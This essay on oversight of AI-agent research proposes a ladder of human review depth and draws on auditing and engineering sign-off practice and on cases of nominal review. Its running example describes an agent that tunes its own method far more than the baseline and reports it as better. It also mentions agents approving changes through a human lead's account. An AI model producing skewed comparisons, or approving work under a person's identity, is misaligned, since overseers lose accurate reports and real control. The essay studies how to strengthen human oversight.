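Reverts are an even weaker measure for research. A faulty feature annoys users, who complain. If researchers wrongly conclude from an experiment that a new method works, the code may run without errors for months, and no one will have a reason to revert it.

Some evidence also suggests that automated reviewers share blind spots. paddo examined 51 cases in which a model from another company reviewed a change that Claude had already reviewed. In 45 of them, the second model found at least one bug that Claude then confirmed, and in 29 it found a serious one. One of these bugs let a user read other users' files. The numbers are rough, as paddo acknowledges. Claude had reviewed at medium effort, some code changed between the two reviews, and a single large pull request accounts for 12 of the 29 serious cases. A second company's model seems a worthwhile safeguard,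 but these cases don't show that a human reader would have found the same bugs.

If automated review became better than human review in every respect, the team would be right to stop asking people to read the code, and the work would then be more autonomous than before. Whether a change is safe is a separate question from who did the work. A change that agents wrote, tested and approved may be safe and still belong at level 5 of Epoch AI's scale, while a program that a researcher writes and checks by hand is human work even though it may contain a disastrous bug.

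Keeping the questions separate would make the team's policy a good source of data. The company has already decided that an agent-written pull request in the zero-person tier needs no human approval, so nobody has to guess whether an approval was real. The team already tracks the median and the 95th percentile of human approvals per pull request. The share of merged changes with no human approval would be more informative, because the median could be one even if a large minority of changes had none. Companies could report that share without losing any of the efficiency they gain from the policy.

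Greiler's *From Peer Review to Self-Review* stresses that code review also spreads knowledge through a team and maintains a shared understanding of the system, which bears on classification. Wang and colleagues accept this as the second of review's two purposes. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the Claude Code team's claim that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the code. That is probably true of most large programs, whoever wrote them. But if a research team stops reading its agents' work, its members may gradually lose the competence they need to supervise it, even if each unread change was safe.

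### A ladder of review depth

The legal tests classify human involvement only as meaningful or not, which is too coarse for describing research. The five-level scale below is an original proposal, not an established standard. It pairs each kind of review with the strongest statement about the work that the review would justify.

| Rung | What the reviewer did | Evidence to look for | What a company could then say |
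|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No examination | Approved the work without opening it | Only the approval | "An agent did this work, and a person's approval is on record" |
| 1. Reliance on test results | Confirmed that the tests and automated reviews had passed | A response to a failed check, but none to the content | "An agent did this work, and it passed automated checks" |
| 2. Reading the change | Read the code or text closely enough to ask for corrections | Questions or corrections that depend on the content | "A person read this work" |
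| 3. Checking the claims independently | Tested the main findings against something other than the agent's account | A recalculation, a repeated run, or a comparison with earlier results | "A person verified these findings" |
| 4. Judging the design | Considered whether the question and method were right, with power to redirect the work | A plan sent back, a changed comparison, or reasons for leaving the design alone | "A person supervised this research" |

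The 40-change project from the previous section shows what a reviewer on each rung might catch. The agent gave the current training method five tuning attempts and the new method fifty, then reported that the new one performed better. A reviewer on rung 1 would see 40 sets of passed tests. A reviewer on rung 2 would read 40 tidy changes and might correct a bug or two, but could easily miss the unfair comparison, because the two methods were tuned in different changes.

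A rung 3 review would help only if the reviewer checked the right thing. Recalculating the averages in the summary would confirm them, since the agent's arithmetic was correct. Repeating the comparison with equal tuning would reveal the problem, but would require another round of experiments. Before the agent ran anything, a reviewer on rung 4 could have asked how it planned to tune each method. That question takes a minute, so a deeper review can be quicker than a shallower one if it happens early enough.

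A person can judge a design well without having read the code. A research lead may argue with an agent's plan for an hour, change the baseline, and then rely on tests for the 6,000 lines that implement it. She has supervised the research, but her company can't say that a person has read the code. The assessor should record the rung separately for the design, the code and the conclusion, because a single number would either leave out her work on the design or imply that she had read the code.

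A reviewer can verify a finding without reading all the code. They could read only the few changes that determined the comparison, then rerun it with equal tuning.

Reviewers will increasingly use AI for the checking itself, and they can still reach a higher rung if they decide what needs checking and look at the evidence that comes back. A researcher who asks a second model whether the work is sound and reads only its verdict is relying on an automated check, which is rung 1 even when the model comes from another company. But if she suspects the baseline, tells an agent to rerun it with fifty attempts, and examines the new results, she has checked the claim independently.

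### Choosing the rung a claim requires

How deep a review must go depends on how the company wants to classify the work. If it reports a contribution as autonomous, classification requires no human review, though the company may still want one for safety. This means the classification doesn't conflict with risk-based policies like the Claude Code team's. A team can leave low-risk work unread and count it as level 5, and it has to review more deeply only if it wants to call the work supervised.

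On Epoch AI's scale, a contribution that an agent carried out from start to finish would be at level 5 if the review reached only rung 0 or 1. A reviewer who verifies the findings before anyone relies on them, and who can reject them, seems enough for level 4, where a human supervises and approves. Judging the design would also support level 4, and closely directing the work throughout could support level 3. Rung 2 is harder to place because Epoch AI rates tasks separately. An assessor could put the coding at level 4, because a person read it and could correct it, and the interpretation of the results at level 5, because no one examined it.

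A rule that restricts AI systems from improving themselves should require deeper review. The IDAIS statement's "explicit human approval" would offer little protection if rung 2 satisfied it, since a person can read every line of a training program without considering whether to build the model. For work that leads directly to a more capable system, approval should require rung 4 review of the decision to proceed and rung 3 review of the evidence behind it. This would slow some projects, but only those for which someone has already decided that human approval matters.

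The ladder describes what reviewers did, but someone can rerun an experiment and still misread the result, so competence needs a separate test. Assessors will also be unable to place many approvals on any rung, because the reviewer left no record and has forgotten the work. They should mark these as unknown and publish how many there are. To reduce that number, a company can ask reviewers to note at the time what they examined and what would have made them refuse. An assessor can then compare a sample of those notes with the work.

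## Deciding what a signature certifies: practice in auditing and engineering

A reviewer's note about what they examined is worth little if nothing happens to reviewers who write false ones. Auditors and engineers have worked under rules against such false statements for decades. In both professions, one person signs for work done mostly by others, and the rules set out what the signer must do before signing. Such a signature is a kind of sign-off, a formal statement that work meets a standard, made by a named person who is accountable for it.

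### How an audit reaches the partner

An audit is an independent examination of a company's accounts. Junior staff do much of the testing, for example by comparing recorded sales with invoices, and write up each test in a workpaper, which more experienced staff review. The engagement partner, a partner in the audit firm, leads the audit and reviews its most important judgements. A second reviewer then has to agree before the firm can release its report. In the United States, the firm signs the report and names the engagement partner in a separate public filing.

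The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation that Congress established, writes the rules for audits of US public companies. Under its supervision standard, *AS 1201*, the partner leading the audit, or a senior colleague who is helping, should tell staff before testing begins what each procedure is for, how and when to carry it out, and what could affect the result. Staff should bring significant problems to their supervisors during the audit. The supervisors then check that staff did and documented the work, that it achieved its purpose, and that the results support the conclusions.

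The last of these checks would have caught the unevenly tuned comparison in the 40-change project, because its results did not support the conclusion that the new method was better.

A partner can delegate much of the review but keeps the responsibility. The partner must personally review enough of the documentation to determine that the team carried out the audit as planned, that its significant judgements were appropriate, and that the evidence supports the report. The standard sets no number of hours or pages. Supervision should be closer where the risk of a serious misstatement is higher, and it also depends on each team member's knowledge and skill. By the same logic, if an agent writes excellent code but often compares methods unfairly, its comparisons need close supervision and its code needs much less.

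When a lead auditor relies on another firm for part of an audit, perhaps at a foreign subsidiary, it should obtain a written description of the tests the other firm plans and decide whether to change them. It should later obtain a written statement that the other firm followed the lead auditor's instructions. If the work needs closer supervision, the lead auditor may have to design the tests itself. A research lead could treat an agent's plan in much the same way, but comparing the plan with the runs would be more trustworthy than the agent's own assurance that it followed the plan.

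### Records that a stranger can follow

The PCAOB has detailed rules about what the record of the partner's review must contain. The version of its *AS 1215* that takes effect on 15 December 2026 requires documentation to "clearly demonstrate that the work was in fact performed" and to show who did the work, who reviewed it, and when the review took place. An experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit must be able to understand from it what the team did, found and concluded.

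This requires more than a list of names and dates. Auditors who inspect a sample of invoices should record which ones, for instance every 40th invoice starting with number 452. A researcher who reviewed an agent's experiment could list the runs whose raw results she opened, so that an assessor could open the same ones. Auditors must also keep significant information that contradicts their conclusions, along with records of how the team resolved disagreements. In an agent's project, the contradictory information would include the runs that went against the reported finding.

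The partner and other supervisors must finish their reviews before the firm releases its report. The firm then has 14 days to assemble the final file, down from 45 under the earlier rule. After that, nobody may delete anything from it, and anyone who adds a document must give their name, the date and the reason. If the file doesn't show that the team did a piece of work, the auditor needs other persuasive evidence that it did, and an oral explanation alone is not enough.

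That last rule would count against the two researchers who discussed the work for an hour at a whiteboard and then approved the final version within seconds. They had reviewed the work properly, but an auditor in their position would need a written record. For a published statistic on AI research, the strict rule seems right, and an assessor who finds no written record of the discussion should mark the review depth as unknown.

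### A second reviewer for the whole audit

The second reviewer in an audit, called the engagement quality reviewer, considers the significant judgements in the audit as a whole. Software teams also ask for a second person's approval, but that person usually approves one change at a time. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1220*, the audit reviewer must be competent enough to have led the audit and should not make decisions for the team. Someone who was the engagement partner in either of the two previous audits of the same company can't take the role, although some small firms are exempt.

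The reviewer discusses the audit with the partner, reads the documentation behind the main judgements, and evaluates how the team responded to the most serious risks. The client can't use the report until the reviewer approves it. The reviewer may approve it only if, after doing this with due professional care, they know of no significant deficiency. The condition about care is essential because someone who had read nothing would also know of no deficiency. The file must therefore identify the documents the reviewer examined.

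Compliance Week's *PCAOB* reports that the board criticized the quality controls relating to these reviews at 42% of the firms it inspected in 2022. The figure is a share of firms, so it doesn't mean that 42% of the reviews were inadequate. But it suggests that requiring a qualified and independent reviewer is much easier than getting a thorough review from one.

### BF Borgers and the invented reviews

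In May 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2024) charged the audit firm BF Borgers and its owner, Benjamin Borgers, with fraud affecting more than 1,500 filings. Its order found that, at Borgers's direction, staff had copied workpapers from earlier audits, changed the dates, and passed them off as new. The files described planning meetings that had never taken place and falsely showed that Borgers and a quality reviewer had reviewed and approved the work. The order covered 369 clients, and at least 75% of the filings that used the firm's work relied on audits or reviews that broke the standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board.

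The firm agreed to pay $12 million and Borgers $2 million, without admitting or denying the findings. Both accepted permanent suspensions from practising before the SEC as accountants, which ended the firm's public company work.

Hamilton & Associates Law Group's *SEC permanently bans BF Borgers and its owner Benjamin Borgers* reports that BF Borgers's software let individuals sign off on workpapers electronically. Borgers gave one staff member several usernames, and that person signed as the staff auditor, the partner and the quality reviewer within seconds, far faster than anyone could have reviewed the work. Bank employees who signed mortgage affidavits in bulk also signed faster than they could have reviewed them. The software recorded which account signed but not who was using it, as at Bashi AI, where agents approved changes through the technical lead's account.

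An earlier inspection of the firm had found signs of trouble (PCAOB, 2022). Its public company clients had increased from 80 in 2019 to 168. One partner was responsible for 147 audits in a year. Working 2,000 hours on nothing else, that partner could have spent an average of less than 14 hours on each. Two quality reviewers had 103 and 74 audits. In one audit, staff prepared or reviewed a significant number of workpapers after the firm had released its report.

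In all ten audits the inspectors examined, the files did not fully show what the quality reviewer had done. The documentation rules had not stopped the firm from inventing reviews, but they required specific records, so inspectors could see when those were missing. However, the warning about workload reached the public slowly, because the PCAOB publishes criticisms of a firm's quality controls only if the firm fails to deal with them within 12 months. An AI developer could let outsiders see the equivalent of the 147 audits much sooner by publishing, without names, how many contributions each reviewer is responsible for.

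CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Punishes Audit Partner for Altering Workpapers, Thwarting Processes* describes a partner named Maughan who gave inspectors altered workpapers from five audits. He had changed them months after the files should have been final, in some cases by adding misleading sign-off dates. An AI company should therefore store review notes where neither the reviewer nor an agent can change them, and add any correction as a separate, dated entry.

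### The plan to publish partner hours

Investors normally can't see how much of an audit was done by senior staff. *Firm and Engagement Metrics* (2024), a rule the PCAOB adopted that November, would have required firms to report the hours that partners and managers worked relative to those of junior staff, both for each audit of a larger listed company and across all such audits. Firms would also have reported the average weekly workload of their partners and managers. The PCAOB expected the cost to be modest, partly because firms already recorded the hours for another filing.

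The board offered hours, workload and experience as partial substitutes for care and professional scepticism, which it accepted "cannot be measured and quantified directly". It acknowledged that unusually high partner involvement could mean that an audit was especially complex or had run into unexpected problems. Audit firms broadly supported some of the firm-wide figures but generally opposed publishing any for individual audits. They argued that only a client's audit committee, the directors who oversee the audit, knew enough to interpret the figures for individual audits. Investors' groups broadly supported the metrics.

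The rule needed the SEC's approval and never took effect. The PCAOB withdrew it on 11 February 2025, a month before the SEC's deadline for acting on it (SEC, *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Withdrawal of Proposed Rules*, 2025). Journal of Accountancy's *PCAOB withdraws proposed rules requiring extensive firm and engagement metrics* quotes the AICPA, the accountants' professional body, calling the decision "the right one". *In a Win for Audit Firms, PCAOB Withdraws Transparency Rules* (Ho, 2025) reports that the PCAOB indicated it would do more work on the subject, but that it was unclear whether a revised rule would follow.

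Policy has since moved further from disclosure. In September 2026 the PCAOB (2026) adopted amendments that narrow its requirements for the metrics firms share with outsiders and remove a requirement for an external quality-control function. The amendments also need the SEC's approval. The hours rule was never in force, so it can't show whether publishing senior people's hours would have improved supervision. It does show how firms might respond to a similar proposal for AI research. The companies that would have to publish the figures already hold most of the data, and they can fairly object that outsiders will misread it.

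### Responsible charge in engineering

An auditor reports on accounts that someone else prepared. An engineer who signs a design is more like a research lead, because the design is the engineer's own product even when assistants did the calculations and drawings.

US states license engineers individually. Many base their rules on a model law from the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying, the association of state licensing boards. Engineers mark final drawings with a seal that carries their name and licence number. They may seal only work that they prepared or that others prepared under their responsible charge, which the model law defines as "direct control and personal supervision" of engineering work.

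Sealing plans without having had this control is known as plan stamping, and licensing boards can punish it even if the plans are sound. One reason is that building officials and the public rely on the seal because they can't check every calculation themselves. Another is that an unlicensed designer could otherwise practise engineering by paying a licensed engineer for a stamp. A finished drawing also may not show which loads the designer forgot to consider, whereas an engineer who took part in the design had a chance to ask about them.

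The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) does not consider an engineer to be in responsible charge if they only review documents after someone else has prepared them, without having been involved in the design. This is stricter than the ladder of review depth, which accepts timely independent verification of an agent's findings for level 4. The difference seems defensible, because a researcher can often rerun an experiment to check a result, whereas an engineer can't build a hotel a second time to check its design.

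Florida's rules on successor engineers offer a compromise in which an engineer can take responsibility for finished work but has to do nearly as much as someone involved from the start. To reuse documents that another engineer has sealed, the successor must be able to show that he or she recreated all the work behind them, including the calculations, but does not have to redraw the plans. Under a similar rule, someone signing for an agent's experiment would have to check the design and the main result afresh but could leave the agent's code and charts as they were.

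A heavy workload does not excuse an engineer from checking the plans he seals. In Case 86-2, the NSPE's Board of Ethical Review considered the chief engineer of a large firm, who sealed plans his staff had prepared. He helped set the concept and requirements, looked at parts of the design as it progressed, and answered technical questions. But the firm had so many projects that he found it impossible to check the designs in detail, so he relied on his confidence in the people he had hired. The board concluded that it was unethical for him to seal plans he had neither prepared nor checked in detail.

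A research lead with a dozen agents may be in a similar position. The chief engineer's part in the concept could count as rung 4 on the ladder for the design, while his review of the details might reach only rung 0 or 1. The opinion supports recording the two separately, because his contribution to the concept did not justify a seal on the calculations.

### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On 17 July 1981, two suspended walkways fell into the crowded lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, Missouri, killing 114 people and injuring about 200 more. The cause was a change to how the walkways hung from the ceiling.

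The second-floor walkway hung directly below the fourth-floor one. In the original design, long steel rods ran from the ceiling, through the beams of the upper walkway, and down to the lower one. The rods carried the weight of both walkways, but the nut under each upper beam supported only the upper walkway. The company that made the steelwork replaced each long rod with two shorter ones, one from the ceiling to the upper beam and the other from the upper beam to the lower walkway. The lower walkway now hung from the upper one, so the nut under each upper beam had to support both. If each walkway put the same load on the connection, the change doubled the load on the nut.

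Federal investigators found that even the original connection would have had only about 60% of the strength the city's building code required. The change roughly halved that strength. Someone who checked only whether the rods were thick enough would have missed the danger, because the rods were not the weak point.

Jack Gillum, head of the structural engineering firm, had sealed the structural drawings, and Daniel Duncan was the engineer in charge of the project. The steel company's detailed drawings showed the two-rod arrangement, and the engineering firm returned them with its review stamp. Nobody at the firm had calculated whether the connection would hold. The steel company said it had telephoned to have the change approved, but the engineers denied this.

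Missouri's licensing board brought a disciplinary case, and the hearing ended in findings of gross negligence, misconduct and unprofessional conduct. Both engineers lost their Missouri licences, and the firm lost its certificate to practise. Gillum and Duncan appealed, arguing among other things that engineers customarily left the design of such connections to the steel company. The Missouri Court of Appeals upheld the discipline in *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors* (1988), holding that an engineer could have others do the work but could not pass on the responsibility that came with the seal.

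The case shows that a review stamp can conceal a danger. The two-rod arrangement was visible on the drawings, but it looked like a convenience for the people assembling the steel. To notice the danger, someone had to trace the weight of both walkways through the connection. The unequal tuning budgets in the agent's project were similarly visible but easy to miss.

The discipline came only after the collapse led investigators to the drawings. A false research finding may cause no visible failure, so a system of research sign-offs would need routine inspections like the PCAOB's.

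### Designs drafted by AI

The NSPE's Board of Ethical Review has since applied responsible charge to the use of AI. In Case 24-02, an engineer used AI software to write a report and draft design documents for a client. He checked the report thoroughly but reviewed the design documents only at a high level. The client then found that some dimensions were misaligned and that a safety feature required by local regulations was missing.

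The board treated the AI software much like other design tools and did not object to its use as such. It faulted the engineer for failing to maintain responsible charge of the design. It also concluded that he had no general duty to tell the client about the AI unless their contract required it. The opinion gives ethical guidance and does not change any state's licensing law.

The conclusion about disclosure is the most important one for classifying work. An engineer who directed and checked a design may properly seal it even if AI largely drafted it, and the seal will look the same as on a design that people drew. Accountants may soon have to settle similar questions. Texas State Board Report's *AI and the Texas CPA* (2026) notes that generative AI can help with research, data analysis and drafting, and raises questions of competence and professional responsibility.

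### What gives the signatures force

Auditors' and engineers' signatures carry weight because of the duties and penalties attached to them. The table lists five of these and what might replace each in AI research.

| Support | Auditing | Engineering | Possible version for an agent's research |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named person | The engagement partner answers for the whole audit | The engineer who seals the plans answers for them | One researcher answers for the whole contribution, however many changes it took |
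| Involvement before the end | The partner instructs the team before testing starts | The engineer controls the design while others prepare it | The researcher approves a dated plan before the main runs |
| Records for outsiders | An unconnected auditor can follow the file | Calculations support the drawings | The notes identify the runs examined and the corrections made |
| An independent second reviewer | Required before the firm releases its report | Often a building official, but the seal doesn't depend on one | Someone outside the project judges the comparison as a whole |
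| Loss of licence | The SEC can bar an auditor from practising before it | A state board can revoke a licence | None at present |

Each safeguard makes up for a weakness in another. At BF Borgers, the files named a partner and a second reviewer, but usernames alone were enough to fabricate their sign-offs. Inspectors could test the records, and the SEC could end the firm's practice. At the Hyatt Regency, real engineers sealed the drawings but lacked control over a detail that changed late.

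Early involvement and the records deserve the most weight in deciding whether a person supervised research. A researcher who changed the plan before the runs has influenced the work, regardless of any penalty she might face for a false statement.

### Where the comparison with AI research fails

AI researchers don't need a licence, so no outside board can take one away. A company could withdraw a careless reviewer's right to approve work, but it may also benefit from the approvals. Borgers owned the firm that fabricated the reviews, and a regulator had to stop him. A developer's internal register of approved reviewers would help against individual laziness, but much less against a management that wanted more signatures.

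Research also has few settled standards for a signature to refer to. The investigators in Kansas City could compare the connection's strength with what the building code required and report how far it fell short. No code specifies how many tuning attempts a baseline needs, and two competent researchers may disagree about whether a comparison was fair. A researcher who certifies that an experiment is "sound" therefore promises very little. Researchers would do better to certify facts that someone else can check, such as that both methods had the same tuning budget.

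The most important difference is that a signature in auditing or engineering certifies quality, responsibility or control, rather than who did the work. An audit partner's approval doesn't mean that the partner tested the invoices, and readers of the report know that staff did most of the work. An engineer's seal doesn't mean that the engineer drew the plans, either. A reader who wants to know who did the work has to look elsewhere. The PCAOB's documentation standard treats performing the work and reviewing it as separate facts, and calls for the names of the people who did each.

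A sign-off on an agent's research can therefore support a claim that a person supervised the work, if that person did what the sign-off describes, but it doesn't make the work human. A company that counted an experiment as human because a researcher had signed for it would be using the signature as proof of who did the work, which neither an auditor's nor an engineer's signature certifies.

### A signature as a way to find someone to blame

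Some critics would object that sign-offs mainly provide someone to blame. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies technology and society, named the problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person who had little control over an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. One of Elish's examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. The autopilot disconnected, the pilots suddenly had to fly the aircraft by hand, and much of the later attention went to their mistakes.

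The objection applies to many reviewers of agents' work. Suppose a junior researcher has to approve thirty changes a day, didn't choose the experiments, and would annoy her director by delaying them. If one of the experiments is badly wrong, her name is on the approval. Making her sign a longer statement would increase her share of the blame without giving her more time or authority.

Responsible charge partly answers this objection, because an engineer who lacks control over a design may not seal it and should withhold the signature. Gillum ran the firm and could have had the connection calculated, unlike a junior employee caught between a machine and managers. Likewise, a company should ask for a signature only from someone who can stop the work, and should treat a refusal as an ordinary result of review.

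That reply works only if people are in a position to refuse. Engineers have employers and deadlines too, and the chief engineer in Case 86-2 presumably felt that he had to seal plans he had no time to check. Sanctions on the organisation help, since they give managers a reason to provide that time. Gillum's firm lost its certificate when the two engineers lost their licences, and BF Borgers paid a penalty six times as large as its owner's. An AI developer that published a false figure should likewise answer for it as a company, instead of blaming the researchers who clicked "approve".

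A building usually can't go ahead without a seal on its design, but an agent's experiment can go ahead without being classified as supervised. A reviewer who had no time to look at the work can say so, and the company can count it as autonomous. Nobody then has to take the blame for a review that never happened, unless the company would be penalized under a cap or target for reporting the work as autonomous.

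### A possible sign-off for agents' research

The Developer Certificate of Origin shows that a short standard text can work across thousands of contributors. A sign-off for research could be more specific and ask signers to mark each statement as true or false:

- (a) The signer approved the question and the method before the main experiments ran, and gives the date.
- (b) The signer examined the results, runs and files listed.
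- (c) The signer checked the main finding against something other than the agent's account, and describes the check.
- (d) The signer could have rejected the work, and nobody had yet relied on it.
- (e) An agent carried out the parts of the work listed.

This wording is an original proposal. Statement (e) separates authorship from review, and the others correspond to the kinds of evidence on the ladder. Signers must be able to answer "false" to any of the statements, even to all of the first four.

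The person who approved the agent's 40 changes could truthfully list them under (b), along with the results she compared with the summary. She could also mark (d) as true if the team had not yet used the finding. But she would have to mark (a) and (c) as false, because she saw the method only after the agent had used it and never tested the comparison independently. Her company could then report that a person had read the work, but not that a person had supervised the research.

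## Using time records to judge a review

An assessor can use time records to check a researcher's signed statement that she examined an agent's results. Time on review is the recorded time a reviewer spent on the material before approving it. Careful reading takes some minimum time, so a very short review can rule it out, unless the reviewer already knew the material. A long review doesn't prove that the reviewer read carefully, because she could have left the file open for an hour without looking at it.

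Software companies have published little evidence of this kind. Two American cases, one in health insurance and one in mortgage lending, show more clearly what time and volume can prove.

### Cigna's claim denials

Cigna, a US health insurer, uses a process called PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") to handle claims for some low-cost tests and treatments. Software checks whether Cigna covers the procedure for the diagnosis on the claim. If so, Cigna pays automatically. Otherwise the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, who can sign a denial.

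In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported on internal documents about this process. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said that denying 50 at a time took "all of 10 seconds".

Cigna disputes this account. The Cigna Group's *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process* says that PxDx covers only about 50 procedures and that Cigna automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks this way. In a court filing, the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the company calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says the directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. Neither document gives a different average review time.

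The number of denials gives a rougher estimate of review time that doesn't depend on the disputed average. According to a Cigna spreadsheet seen by ProPublica, one medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. If she had worked 40 eight-hour days on nothing else, she could have spent at most 9.5 seconds on each. Former Cigna doctors confirmed that the spreadsheet counted denials, and Cigna did not answer detailed questions about it.

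Nine seconds may be enough to confirm that two codes don't match, which the software had already established, but not to study a patient's records. Whether the reviews were adequate therefore depends on what the doctors had to do. Patients who sued Cigna in 2023 argue that their health plans promised a doctor's own judgement. Hilton (2025) reports in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* that the judge rejected Cigna's reading of the plan, under which an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

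The ruling is encouraging for anyone who wants approval to require more than a click, but it interprets one plan's wording at an early stage of the case. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025) explains that the judge was deciding Cigna's motion to dismiss. At that stage, a court assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true. He dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits but let the claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition continue.

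In August 2026, the case was still far from trial, and the court had not yet determined how long the doctors spent on each claim. Two of the six named plaintiffs remained after another left under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). Later that month, the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) recorded that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. It proposed 29 October as the plaintiffs' deadline for asking to represent a wider class of patients.

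### The mortgage robo-signers

The evidence about the mortgage companies is stronger, because many signers admitted under oath or in interviews that they had not checked the documents. In many US states a lender has to go to court to foreclose on a home, and an employee often swears in an affidavit that the details of the debt are correct. In 2010 reports emerged that employees were signing thousands of these affidavits without verifying them, a practice that became known as robo-signing.

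The inspector general of the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), which insures mortgages, investigated the five largest mortgage servicers. The table uses figures from three of the resulting reports, all published in 2012: *Ally Financial, Incorporated Foreclosure and Claims Process Review*, *Bank of America Corporation Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* and *Wells Fargo Bank Foreclosure and Claims Process Review*. The last column gives the most time each person could have spent on an average document. For the first two rows, it assumes an eight-hour day with no other work.

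| Signer | Documents signed | Most time for each |
|---|---|---|
| Team leader at Ally | 400 a day | 72 seconds |
| Some signers at Wells Fargo | Up to 600 a day | 48 seconds |
| "Manager 4" at Bank of America | 100 in half an hour or less | 18 seconds |
| "Manager 2" at Bank of America | 8,884 in July 2010, in up to two hours a day | 17 seconds |

Manager 2 had testified that she spent two to three minutes on each document. At two minutes each, she could have reviewed 1,260 documents by working two hours a day over the 21 working days of that July, about a seventh of the number in the bank's logs. A notary recalled that half the documents were duplicates, but removing half would still leave only 34 seconds for each remaining document. Manager 2 may have been describing a quieter month, but her average over two years was about 2,800 documents a month, more than twice the 1,260 she could have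 reviewed at that pace. Reviewers' own estimates of their time are therefore weak evidence until someone compares them with a count.

A manager at Wells Fargo and her staff began to read and verify the affidavits before signing them, intending to continue for two weeks to prove that the department needed more people. Within days the backlog was so large that senior management noticed and told her to go back to signing without reading. An AI company could run the same trial by asking a team, for one week, to read everything before approving it. If approvals fell to a fifth of their usual number, the company would have good reason to doubt its ordinary reviews.

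In February 2012 the five servicers agreed to a $25 billion settlement, which a federal judge approved that April, according to JURIST's *Federal judge approves $25 billion mortgage foreclosure settlement* (2012). The Justice Department's *$25 Billion Mortgage Servicing Agreement Filed in Federal Court* describes $20 billion in relief for homeowners, $5 billion in cash payments to federal and state governments, and new standards to prevent robo-signing. The $25 billion covered other abuses in handling loans and foreclosures as well as robo-signing.

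Cigna and Bank of America both tracked productivity with figures they could have used to detect nominal review. Cigna's medical directors received monthly scorecards of how fast they cleared PxDx cases. Bank of America's performance reviews compared document staff with a standard of 49 affidavits an hour, or 73 seconds each. An AI company that tracks how quickly its reviewers clear their queue may already have the data an assessor needs.

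### How fast people can review code

A review of code is harder to judge by time than a review of an affidavit, because the time needed varies much more. Research on the subject goes back to the formal inspections that Michael Fagan developed at IBM in the 1970s, in which a small team went through code together at a planned pace. Many of the figures programmers still quote come from a mid-2000s study of about 2,500 reviews at Cisco, the network equipment company.

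AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* concludes from the Cisco data that a single review should cover about 200 lines of code, and never more than 400, at less than 500 lines an hour. The programming magazine Dr. Dobb's reported that engineers did best at about 300 lines an hour or less, and that their effectiveness dropped sharply after about an hour. A reviewer who works for six hours in a day therefore probably accomplishes less than six times as much as in the first hour.

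The study is a limited basis for a rule. Reviewers' speeds varied enormously, and Conley, a software developer who examined the study on his blog, found no clear explanation in it for the variation. The study also defined a defect as any code change that would not have happened without the review, which could include a better variable name.

Conley also notes that reviewers seemed to find defects at a fairly constant rate per hour. Dr. Dobb's puts the rate at about 15 defects an hour. If it held at every speed, a reviewer reading 300 lines an hour would find 50 defects per thousand lines, and one reading 1,500 would find 10. Both would find the same number of defects per hour, but the faster reviewer would leave many more in each thousand lines she approved.

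AI tools have probably made these speeds out of date, though the recent evidence is mixed. *Intuition to Evidence* (2025) cites an experiment with more than 200 engineers in which an AI assistant cut review time per line by 40%. With that reduction, a reviewer who had covered 400 lines an hour would cover about 670. However, the faster review may be less thorough, because the reviewer may have accepted the assistant's summary instead of reading the code.

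*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed 2,590 people and found that 82% had used AI for review, and that most thought it had improved the speed and quality of their reviews. Participants in another survey, *The Fast and Spurious* (2025), complained that AI-generated code takes more effort to review, because colleagues produce it quickly and leave others to understand and correct it. Both findings can be true, because AI can speed up the review of a given change while also increasing the number of changes and making some of them harder to follow.

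Screen recordings measure review time more directly. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) analysed recordings of 44 tasks in which developers could use AI. The developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output, and 75% said they read every line of AI-generated code. Both can be true, since they rejected more than half of what the AI produced and the tools of early 2025 wrote much less than today's agents. But 9% of an eight-hour day is 43 minutes, enough to read fewer than 300 lines at 400 lines an hour. Developers who spent the same share of their time on review today could not read every line of an agent's larger output.

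A single limit on review speed would therefore give the wrong result for many reviews. A reviewer can check a thousand lines of repetitive test data in minutes, but may need an hour for five lines that change how a model learns. Someone who designed the program will read a change to it faster than a newcomer. If a tool hides code that an agent only moved between files, a reviewer can check a large change quickly and just as carefully.

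### Calculating review capacity

An assessor can allow for this uncertainty by trying several speeds. Suppose a reviewer approves 12,000 lines in a day and logs six hours of review, a rate of 2,000 lines an hour. The largest share of the work she could have read carefully is:

Largest share read = hours of review × careful reading speed ÷ lines approved

A benchmark of 400 lines an hour is midway between the 300 and 500 from the Cisco study. At that speed, a reviewer covers 2,400 lines in six hours, or 20% of the total.

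| Careful reading speed (lines an hour) | Lines covered in six hours | Largest share read | Hours needed for all 12,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,200 | 10% | 60 |
| 400 | 2,400 | 20% | 30 |
| 668 (400 with the AI assistant's 40% time saving) | 4,008 | 33% | 18 |
| 1,000 | 6,000 | 50% | 12 |

Depending on the reading speed assumed, she had time to read 10% to 50% of the 12,000 lines. If all of them needed careful reading, her company could not truthfully claim that a person had read this work closely. The calculation doesn't show which lines she read, and she may have read none.

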